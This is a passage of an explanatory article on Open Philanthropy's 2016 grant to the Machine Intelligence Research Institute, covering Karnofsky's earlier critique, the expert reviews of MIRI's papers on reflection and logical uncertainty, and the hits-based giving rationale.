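# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

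## The funder, the institute and the $500,000 grant

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that does mathematical research meant to keep future artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had twelve researchers review MIRI's recent work, and on the whole they were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway and published its doubts alongside it. Some people see the decision as a sound high-risk bet, others as the result of reviews that could not measure the work, and others as favouritism towards insiders.

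### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. According to GiveWell (2017), it began with a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016 it was called the Open Philanthropy Project, and it did not separate from GiveWell until June 2017. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

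Open Philanthropy's grants for 2016 came to over $100 million, up from under $20 million the year before, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. About $11 million of that went to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The largest AI grant, $5.56 million, started a research centre at UC Berkeley. A machine learning institute in Montreal got $2.4 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, got about $2 million. MIRI's $500,000 was less than 5% of the AI total.

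A staff member investigated each grant and recommended it, and Tuna and Karnofsky then approved it. Nick Beckstead, the program officer for scientific research, led the MIRI investigation. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. In Open Philanthropy's published account of its reasoning, "we" mainly represents the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, who was then executive director.

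Open Philanthropy and MIRI both had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Karnofsky considered himself a member, and Open Philanthropy saw MIRI as part of the community but not part of mainstream academia.

### The institute and its research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote for the public, courted intellectuals and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that the research team doubled in 2015, from three people to six, and then grew more slowly. MIRI's best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, and its executive director in 2016 was Nate Soares.

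MIRI works on the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend (Open Philanthropy's documents of the time used the term "value alignment problem"). A machine that pursues a goal does whatever scores best on the goal its builders gave it, and builders seldom manage to write down everything they care about. In a 2013 discussion that MIRI (2014) summarised, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose makers wanted human happiness but which optimises for the number of smiling faces, and so fills the universe with them. The makers of a weak machine would notice the mistake and fix it, but the makers of a machine far more capable than themselves might not get the chance. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both later reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, took part in the 2013 discussion and found failures of that kind implausible.

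MIRI's response was mostly mathematics. Nobody knew what the dangerous machines would look like, so its researchers studied how an ideal reasoning agent should work, hoping engineers could later build on the theory. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, is the founding document of this programme, known as the Agent Foundations agenda. It divides the work into three parts. The largest, "highly reliable agent design", is about building a system that dependably does what its designers meant it to do. "Error tolerance" is about making sure its inevitable flaws can be corrected, and "value specification" is about giving it the right goals.

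One problem from the first part was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what a reasoner already knows. Textbook probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows. Since the billionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, such a reasoner gives each candidate digit a probability of one or zero. A real machine that has not done the calculation would do better to give each of the ten candidates a probability of one tenth until it learns more. MIRI wanted a general theory of how to handle this uncertainty well, since any machine that plans has to guess at the results of calculations too long to finish. Another problem was how a machine should reason about programs like itself, or about a smarter successor whose choices it cannot predict step by step.

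Little of this looks like deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which already dominated AI in 2016. MIRI began to respond in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning. It planned to split its time between the two agendas (MIRI 2016). But when Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI, hardly any work on the second agenda existed, so it judged MIRI on the first.

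### From critic to funder

Karnofsky had known about MIRI for nine years by then, and for most of that time he had advised against giving it money. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that he first found the topic fascinating but thought he was unqualified to judge it. It mattered most to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous but said he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor.

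In May 2012, Karnofsky published his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which raised three objections to MIRI's argument. One was that MIRI's plan would fail even on its own terms. Even if its researchers designed a superhuman AI with "Friendly" goals and a hundred of the world's most qualified people checked the proof of its safety, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

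He also thought that MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive it. He argued that advanced AI could work the same way, as a "tool" that calculates which action would best serve some aim and reports the answer. MIRI assumed that it would be an "agent", which calculates the best action and carries it out. His remaining objection was that MIRI's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He put the odds above 90 percent that MIRI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He thought its theory would most likely have no effect, and if it did have one, he expected it to raise the risk of human extinction.

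The second half of Karnofsky's critique was about the organisation. He complained that it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, was reluctant to put itself to any test, and believed in its own superior rationality, for which he saw no good evidence. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve MIRI's mission better than giving it.

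The criticism was popular even among MIRI's own followers. Karnofsky had posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky's writings had helped to shape, and it became the most-upvoted article there, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, accepted much of it, especially the part about past competence. He listed many improvements made since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and closer monitoring of the bank accounts, and said that much of this came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Three of the people Karnofsky had thanked for comments on his draft had a part in the 2016 decision: Amodei as a technical adviser, Beckstead as lead investigator and Tuna as the donor.

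The two sides kept talking and published much of what they said. In October 2013 Karnofsky brought Steinhardt and Amodei, both then at Stanford, to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. According to the transcript (MIRI, 2014), he opened by admitting that the three visitors often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. He wanted to know whether MIRI's technical problems would be valuable to anyone and whether it was cultivating the right people. Steinhardt doubted that logic-based approaches would scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky questioned whether statistical testing could give confidence in a superintelligent machine, since it would operate in conditions very unlike those of the tests.

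A second meeting, in January 2014, was about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential) and produced more agreement. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records both sides rejecting the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff is reason enough to donate. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he started funding work on threats such as AI and bioterrorism. Karnofsky replied that he would need less than Good Ventures had. Muehlhauser (2014) published the email exchange that followed as *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*.

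On 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced the grant, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained how Karnofsky had moved from sceptic to advocate, starting with the issue of AI risk. In 2012 he had reasoned that if hardly any computer scientists endorsed MIRI's worries, they probably had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to voice. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people in machine learning and found that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the subject but had no concrete reason for dismissing it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom whose message he thought very close to MIRI's. Instead it drew wide and often favourable attention, and the criticisms he read did not persuade him. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015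 finally changed his mind. He now believed that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

He also gave up much of his argument about tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what works, made agents look easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers.

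The second issue was the effective altruism community. Karnofsky had once thought its members tended to accept extraordinary conclusions on weak arguments. By 2016 he called it the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", partly because the causes it favoured had held up when his own staff investigated them. He acknowledged that changes in his social circle had played a relatively minor part in this change (he shared a house with Beckstead). The third issue was how much weight to put on feedback, meaning trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. Reading the history of philanthropy and science had convinced him that some people achieve a great deal by reasoning alone.

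This is Karnofsky's own account of his motives, though his earlier writing supports parts of it. As early as June 2014, for example, he had written that his best guess was that AI risk was being neglected for no good reason. He said little about MIRI's research. He credited the institute with better management since 2012 and with having seen an important problem early, but he said nothing in favour of its theorems. He had changed his mind about whether MIRI's question mattered. It was still unclear whether its mathematics helped to answer that question, and Open Philanthropy used the reviews to try to find out.

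### The terms

Good Ventures' entry for the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives the date as August 2016 and the purpose as general support, so MIRI could spend the money on any of its work. MIRI (2016) described it as funding for the coming year "with a strong chance of renewal next year". It was the largest grant MIRI had received and its second-largest single contribution of any kind.

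MIRI was not in financial trouble. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in slightly less. For 2016 it projected expenses of $1.8 to $2 million and income of $1.6 to $2 million, excluding Open Philanthropy. It held $2.4 to $2.6 million in reserve, enough for more than a year. The grant covered about a quarter of a year's budget and mainly gave MIRI room to grow. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff.

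Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of its funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its reservations about the Agent Foundations agenda. It saw a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to give about as much to good, though not the very best, academic researchers in the field. MIRI still had to raise the rest of the money it needed elsewhere. MIRI (2016) reported that 251 donors gave $589,248 in its autumn fundraiser, $160,000 short of the target, and that further donations in November and December made up the shortfall.

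Open Philanthropy put a great deal of effort into understanding MIRI's core work and remained unconvinced of its value, but still gave MIRI $500,000 for reasons that lay mostly outside the papers. It summarized the reviews as finding the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the exception of a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought technically impressive and within the reach of relatively few computer scientists. A second paper drew very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy also doubted that the agenda could do much to make AI safer, but called this view "particularly tentative", and some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could have significant value if MIRI pursued them well.

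## What the reviewers said about MIRI's papers

### The review process

Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to evaluate, so it set up a review of individual papers. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, both to learn what one more researcher would be likely to contribute and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers doing the reviewing.

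All five items belonged to highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection, meaning how a machine should reason about programs like itself. Three were finished papers, one was an unpublished draft (*Optimal Predictors*, by Vadim Kosoy), and the last was a result that MIRI later wrote up as *Logical Induction* (2016).

The external reviewers and the advisers had different questions to answer, as Nick Beckstead explained in an email to Nate Soares, which Soares later printed in his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The external reviewers were to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved the understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by someone who cannot work out every consequence of what they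 know. Only the advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) were asked about AI risk. Beckstead wanted them to say how much the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and how much further results of this kind would help with AI risk.

Two advisers read each of the four written papers. The eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each paper on logical uncertainty had two external reviewers, but Open Philanthropy could find only one with the right background for the reflection paper. That makes seven reviews, and Open Philanthropy did not explain why there were eight reviewers. No outsider reviewed the logical induction result, because there was no paper and MIRI had asked to keep the result confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who each wrote a review. Dewey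 also spent his 100 hours on the agenda as a whole, and talked to MIRI's staff many times about how the agenda was supposed to make AI safer. Once the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers spent a day discussing them.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, five from external reviewers and four from advisers. One of the advisers did not give permission to publish. Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews of the other two items, Kosoy's draft and logical induction, and it published only the broad conclusions of the day-long meeting.

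### Reflection

The best-received paper was about programs that replace themselves. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. Its designer could make it accept only updates that come with a proof that they will leave the file alone. The system would then need a proof checker. If updates can never change the checker, the designer has to establish only once that it accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. The problem is harder when an update replaces the checker too, because the old system then has to trust the reasoning of the new one, which may have to trust another after that.

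This is difficult because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If such a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove that it never proves a contradiction, which is what consistency means. So it cannot prove that everything proved by a system as strong as itself is true.

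Fallenstein and Kumar got round this by assuming a series of "inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. A system that assumes n + 1 of them, nested one inside another, can show that whatever follows from assuming n of them is true. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions it allows, will behave safely for t updates. The first version is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it would accept is safe for t. It accepts v only with a proof that, for every t, assuming t cardinals guarantees Safe(t, v). Reflection, the step from "there is a proof of this" to "this is true", requires one more cardinal, but after an update there is also one fewer update left to cover. The two changes cancel, so later versions can use the same argument.

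The two did this in working software, using HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). They modelled HOL4's logic inside itself and wrote about 1,800 lines of code that produce a reflection theorem for a given statement. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that they worked in software because a purely mathematical approach might mislead MIRI about where the engineering difficulties lie. They did run into difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious.

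The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such a tower of reasoning, to any chosen height, in a general-purpose proof assistant. The reviewer estimated that "about 20 people in the world today" had the background to begin a project like this immediately, since it takes both mathematical logic and programming at a level that few people reach in either. Universities could train a few more each year, but students mostly chose more fashionable topics. The reviewer thought that someone with the background could do the implementation in well under a year, but that the design would be less predictable to work out.

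The reviewer had two reservations. Fallenstein and Kumar had motivated their work with self-updating software but had not built any, so the method might still fail at scale. They also had not written a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which self-updating software would need. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward and recommended a follow-on study of one real piece of software. Soares agreed with all this. He reported that Kumar was leading such a project, funded by the Future of Life Institute, and that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

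### Inductive coherence

The other two published papers were about logical uncertainty. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares described two things a good reasoner should do with claims it cannot yet check. First, it should respect logical relations between claims. "This program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most one, even before anyone has run the program. Second, it should learn from frequencies, which is how it would give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of one in ten. MIRI had a method for each and wrote a paper about each.

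*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations. It started from "coherence", an existing standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. A coherent assignment gives every theorem a probability of one, and when two sentences exclude each other, it gives "one or the other" the sum of their probabilities. But no program can compute a coherent assignment, and like textbook probability, it allows no uncertainty about the result of a calculation that nobody has done yet. Researchers had therefore studied programs that approximate coherence. Such a program takes a sentence and a number n, which sets how long it runs, and returns a probability. As n grows, the probabilities approach a coherent assignment. This requirement barely constrains the program along the way, because it could give a sentence any probability until it found a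 proof.

The paper's new standard, inductive coherence, adds requirements for the probabilities a program gives to sentences before they are proved. It applies to sequences of sentences that a computer can write out quickly. If the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of the nth sentences in three such sequences is true, then the probabilities the program gives those three sentences at stage n must approach a total of one as n grows. This holds even if the proofs grow too fast for the program to find them in time. The probabilities must also converge for sequences in which each sentence implies the next, and the probability of a contradiction must go to zero.

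For example, for each n there are ten claims about the digit of pi at place 10^n, one for each possible digit, and exactly one of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the condition on threes extends to any fixed number of alternatives, so an inductively coherent program must eventually give the ten claims probabilities that add up to about one. It need not give each of them 10 percent, and they write in the paper's conclusion that there is no reason to expect this. One external reviewer nonetheless described the 10 percent figure as part of the paper's goal.

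They also gave a program that meets the standard. It picks random programs and treats each one's output as a list of claims. It accepts a list if it cannot find a contradiction with the claims it has already accepted, using proofs whose length doubles with each stage. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims.

Neither external reviewer found mistakes in this paper, and neither thought it mattered much. One of them, who was working on decisions under limited computing power, thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason why these particular conditions were the right ones, or why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The reviewer also pointed out that the program's running time is doubly exponential, growing like 2^(2^n), which has 309 digits at n = 10. The paper did not discuss running time, although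 the subject exists because computing power is limited.

The same reviewer's more serious objection was that the guarantees concern what happens as n grows without end, while someone who has to decide soon can only use the program's answer at a small n. The reviewer strongly suspected that no general method could tell how far an early answer is from the final one. The reviewer also complained that the method had no obvious place for prior beliefs, and that it was unclear whether the final probability meant anything useful for sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and concluded that their authors were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer said this judgement deserved a large grain of salt, and was enthusiastic about the general area.

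The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but acknowledged that others might feel differently. The reviewer also worried about running time and wanted to see natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not.

Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave an example. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms about induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so they give a probability of zero to all of them being true, even if each one is very likely. A reasoner using such a method cannot reason from the axioms of arithmetic. The new method avoids this problem.

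Soares did not concede the point about running time. MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. The best existing theories of ideal reasoning were uncomputable, meaning no program could carry them out however long it ran, and they still could not handle mathematical conjectures. Compared with those theories, Soares wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", and he counted that as progress. This is a fair answer to the objection that the program is slow, but a weaker answer to the objection about early answers, because a theory of reasoning with limited time should describe how good a reasoner's beliefs are when the time runs out.

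### Predictions with delayed answers

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) is about learning from frequencies. A learner sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of larger and larger ones, which take longer and longer to arrive. It can consult a list of forecasters and has to work out which to trust.

In ordinary forecasting problems, the learner can keep a running total of each forecaster's errors and trust the one with the lowest total. The paper gives a simple example of how this fails when answers come late. The forecasters predict one fair coin flip once, a second ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. They see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of the error. An honest forecaster always says 50 percent and loses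 0.25 every time. A gambler who always says heads loses nothing per prediction if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The table shows one possible run.

| Coin | Number of predictions | Result | Honest forecaster's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 |
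| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

After four coins, the gambler has been wrong about three and is still well ahead. The lead swings back and forth forever, because the latest coin always outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If a second gambler always says tails, one of the two will look good after every flip, so no learner can reliably keep up with whoever is ahead.

The paper's algorithm, called EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, each made after they had seen the answer to the previous one in the subset. In the example, every coin then counts once. The honest forecaster loses 0.25 per coin and the gambler about 0.5, so after enough coins the honest one wins. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the list includes a forecaster who makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there will eventually match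 that forecaster's. The proof gives only very weak bounds on how long this takes. In the coin example, 20 coins would take more than ten billion billion predictions, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their bounds weak was "an understatement".

This paper got the harshest reviews. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depended. The proof treats the contest between two forecasters as a kind of random walk, and it requires an already optimal forecaster to have no expected gain or loss at each step apart from a known drift. But the quantities describing each step depended on the total length of the thinned-out sequence, which depends on the future, so they might contain information that nobody could have had at that point. The proof also put a random number into an inequality that holds only for fixed numbers, and it assumed without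 justification that the steps form a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present one. Lemma 8 had similar problems. The reviewer thought the results could not be considered established, but suspected that considerable effort would repair them.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor confirmed in an errata note that the disputed quantities depend only on what has already happened, and proved that the steps form a Markov chain. MIRI then updated the paper. The revised proof handles the random number of steps as the reviewer had suggested, by bounding the probability for each fixed number of steps and adding up the results.

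The same reviewer asked why the paper had ignored the most standard method, the exponentially weighted average. This method averages all the forecasters' predictions, giving each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as their losses grow. Soares answered that he and his co-authors had built the coin example to make this method fail. After the fourth coin in the table, the method would put nearly all its weight on the gambler who says heads, and would bet heavily on heads for the next 10,000 predictions. An obvious repair is to give later predictions less weight, so that every coin counts about the same. The paper also covers this repair, which fails in the same way if the number of predictions per coin grows fast enough. The reviewer had asked whether the simple method would at least work in the long run, and the example shows that it would not.

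The reviewer also questioned the paper's purpose, arguing that if all the computations are of one type, a learner can wait for enough answers and average them, so the delays hardly matter. If they are of several types, the reviewer said, the learner needs some information about which type it is facing. Soares replied that the aim was to give a learner the results of all possible programs and let it find the predictable ones, and that the learner would see each program's number and running time. He admitted that the setup was weird. The reviewer thought it odd, "if not self-defeating", to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about limited computing power.

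The second external reviewer thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first reviewer estimated that an expert such as a junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write up a correct proof. The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different work. The second reviewer was thinking of an algorithm that only has to finish in finite time, which is easy. The paper's main theorem is that the algorithm's predictions converge to the best ones, and that part had gaps.

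The two reviewers also disagreed about earlier research. The second believed that nobody had studied unbounded delays before. The first cited 2013 work that already allowed them, as long as they do not grow too fast, and said that the paper had misdescribed that work.

The second reviewer also doubted the coin example, arguing that the honest forecaster does best in expectation. That is true when the honest forecaster is compared with each gambler separately. But the paper compares it with whichever gambler happens to be ahead, and by that measure its average shortfall never goes away. Soares did not argue the point. He called the review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it, including that the algorithm was easy to find and added little to existing knowledge.

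### The clash between the two methods

Soares could concede so much because he thought the two papers were interesting when taken together. Each paper's method lacks a property that the other's has. The coherence paper acknowledges that its method may never learn that a far digit of pi has a 10 percent chance of being a 7, and the paper on delays acknowledges that EvOp may give contradictory claims probabilities that do not add up properly. MIRI's researchers tried to combine the simplest method for achieving each property and found that the two were incompatible. According to Soares, this was the surprising finding, and work on the incompatibility led to logical induction.

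MIRI had already said in April 2016, before the reviews came in, that the exciting result was separating two notions of good reasoning, and that the open problem was to satisfy both at once. One adviser noticed this and wrote that the clash was perhaps more interesting than the coherence paper itself, but was still not very optimistic. Neither paper proves that the two properties conflict, or even explains in detail why the methods do. At that point MIRI had only a failed attempt to combine two algorithms, and an outsider could not tell from that whether the problem was deep or whether nobody had yet tried the right approach. The unpublished fifth result was the best evidence on this, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it.

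### Whether the work would make AI safer

The best overall rating in the four published reviews by advisers was "fairly typical". One adviser gave it to the reflection paper and thought the work about as promising as other AI safety research they had seen proposed. The adviser agreed that the paper was a real step towards solving its problem, but doubted that future AI systems would have the problem. They reasoned that people learn from experience to trust their own reasoning, and that a machine that weighs evidence in the same way probably could too. They also thought that AI builders were unlikely to understand their systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. But they wrote that anyone who considered the matter open-and-shut had probably not engaged seriously with the argument in favour.

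The other adviser who reviewed the reflection paper thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". They expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but do not rely on proofs. They thought AI that did rely on proofs was probably further off, which made the problem less urgent, and that the problem would be easier to solve in that case. A designer could give the system enough extra axioms to cover some large, fixed number of successors, or let it improve one component at a time.

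Soares replied that MIRI had tried the component-by-component approach and found that it did not help. He said that a fixed number of successors does work in a sense, but that MIRI had no plan to build machines out of theorem provers. It was interested in how the best mathematical models of reasoning break down when a reasoner thinks about itself, and it hoped that studying this would reveal something more general. He argued that a heuristic approximates something, and that if the thing it approximates would not work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He accepted that people would most likely never prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

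The adviser who reviewed the coherence paper objected instead that its standard tested how powerful a reasoner is, and that a weak reasoner can be perfectly safe. A system can miss a pattern without doing harm if it is as uncertain as it ought to be. A system that met the standard could still be dangerous, because at any given moment it might be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. As an example of better research, the adviser cited a fix for Q-learning, a common method by which a machine learns how much reward to expect from its actions. Q-learning tends to be too optimistic, and researchers had recently found a version, double Q-learning, that corrects this bias and performs better. The adviser placed the paper between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that this judgment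 was wrong.

Soares liked the example. He thought machine learning researchers would do that kind of work anyway, so MIRI would add more by working on questions they were likely to neglect.

The adviser who reviewed the paper on delays gave it much the same rating. They said its main assumption removed the hard part of the problem. If some forecaster on the list is already right about long computations as well as short ones, it is unsurprising that a learner can find it. But the adviser had some sympathy for the programme. They thought that logical uncertainty stands in the way of a principled theory of machine learning and that systems people understand in theory are probably safer, which they called a relatively good reason to work on it. They disagreed with MIRI about strategy. MIRI seemed to want to make sure that a system starts with the right set of possible models of the world, whereas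 the adviser would assume that the models are wrong somewhere and try to build systems that can cope with the mistake.

The two sides agreed on much of the technical detail but disagreed about the state of the world. Soares thought two differences explained most of the disagreement. He was more pessimistic about aligning a machine smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI comes first. The papers could not settle either point, but if he was right about both, a theory of ideal reasoning would be worth having even though current systems looked nothing like it.

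Open Philanthropy's account of the meeting fits these reviews. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on the Agent Foundations agenda would be crucial. Some thought that it would help but that progress would be hard. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. This left open how useful the work might be if advanced AI took longer or came about in some other way.

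### The graduate-student comparison

After the meeting, Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers saw the reviewed work as a whole as about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. The advisers thought "unsupervised" was important, because a student with a good supervisor would get substantially more done in the same time.

The published reviews give some idea of where such a figure could come from. The external reviewer of the reflection paper guessed that it took less than a year of combined work. The longest estimate for the paper on delays was a month or two. Nobody gave an estimate for the coherence paper; one external reviewer left the question blank and the other felt unable to judge. With Kosoy's draft and logical induction added, one to three years is not an unreasonable total, although there were hardly any students of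 the kind the reflection paper needed.

The comparison doesn't measure MIRI's overall productivity, because the five items were a sample, which leaned towards newer people at the funder's request. MIRI's staff also did other work in that time, and some of the authors, such as Kumar, who was at the University of Cambridge, were not full-time staff. If the five items were all MIRI had produced, the comparison would be damning, since MIRI had at least three researchers throughout the 18 months and six by the end of 2015, which comes to at least four and a half researcher-years.

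The comparison measured how much work of ordinary academic difficulty the sample represented, not how useful it was for AI safety, which the advisers considered separately. It also took little account of the value of choosing a question that nobody else was working on. It was still relevant to whether Open Philanthropy should pay for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked for newer people's work to learn what an additional researcher would produce, and the results were discouraging.

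## The case that the grant was a sound high-risk bet

The reviews gave Open Philanthropy little reason to pay for more theorems. The best defence of the grant is that a funder can still reasonably back work that it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough. Open Philanthropy had publicly adopted that policy four months before the grant.

### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's essay *Hits-based Giving*. He compared two imaginary $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky considered them equally promising because both had an expected value (the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability) of 500 deaths prevented. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected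 value was high enough.

The example shows only that a high risk of failure is not in itself an objection to a grant. Karnofsky also suspected that the best grants would often be risky ones, as in venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crops in poor countries that helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, an heiress, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in America spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and ended up changing the legal profession. Karnofsky was judging how large these effects were, and left open whether they were good. A funder with one such success could still have done very well overall despite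 many failures.

Karnofsky then asked whether each of the usual rules of careful giving would have blocked successes like these. He rejected the demand for strong evidence because gathering it is expensive, so ideas that have it usually have funders already. He also declined to defer to experts, since a funder who follows expert opinion will seldom find what everyone else has neglected. He wanted to be free to side with some experts when they disagreed, but he would take it as a bad sign if none agreed with Open Philanthropy. He did not require staff to justify every grant fully in writing or to avoid grants that their friends supported.

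Karnofsky wanted staff to look for important and neglected problems on which progress was possible, to think about the best and worst plausible results, and to know the field deeply. In his ideal case, a trusted staff member with that knowledge is very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate, and has already thought about every objection he raises. In a talk that GiveWell (2017) transcribed, he said that about half of a program officer's money should go to grants that he and Tuna found convincing, and another 40 percent to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 percent could go to grants that made no sense to them.

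MIRI had an unusual approach that few others appreciated, and it received the money without conditions. But an ideal high-risk grant also needs a specialist who believes in the work, and the published account of this grant does not mention one. Dewey, Beckstead and Karnofsky all remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core work, so they needed other reasons to support it.

### The reasons for the grant

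Open Philanthropy gave eight main reasons for the grant, and only two were directly about MIRI's research. One was Open Philanthropy's doubt about its own assessment of that research. MIRI had worked on the technical side of AI risk for years while few others did, and it was hard to find people who were clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the alignment problem. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it.

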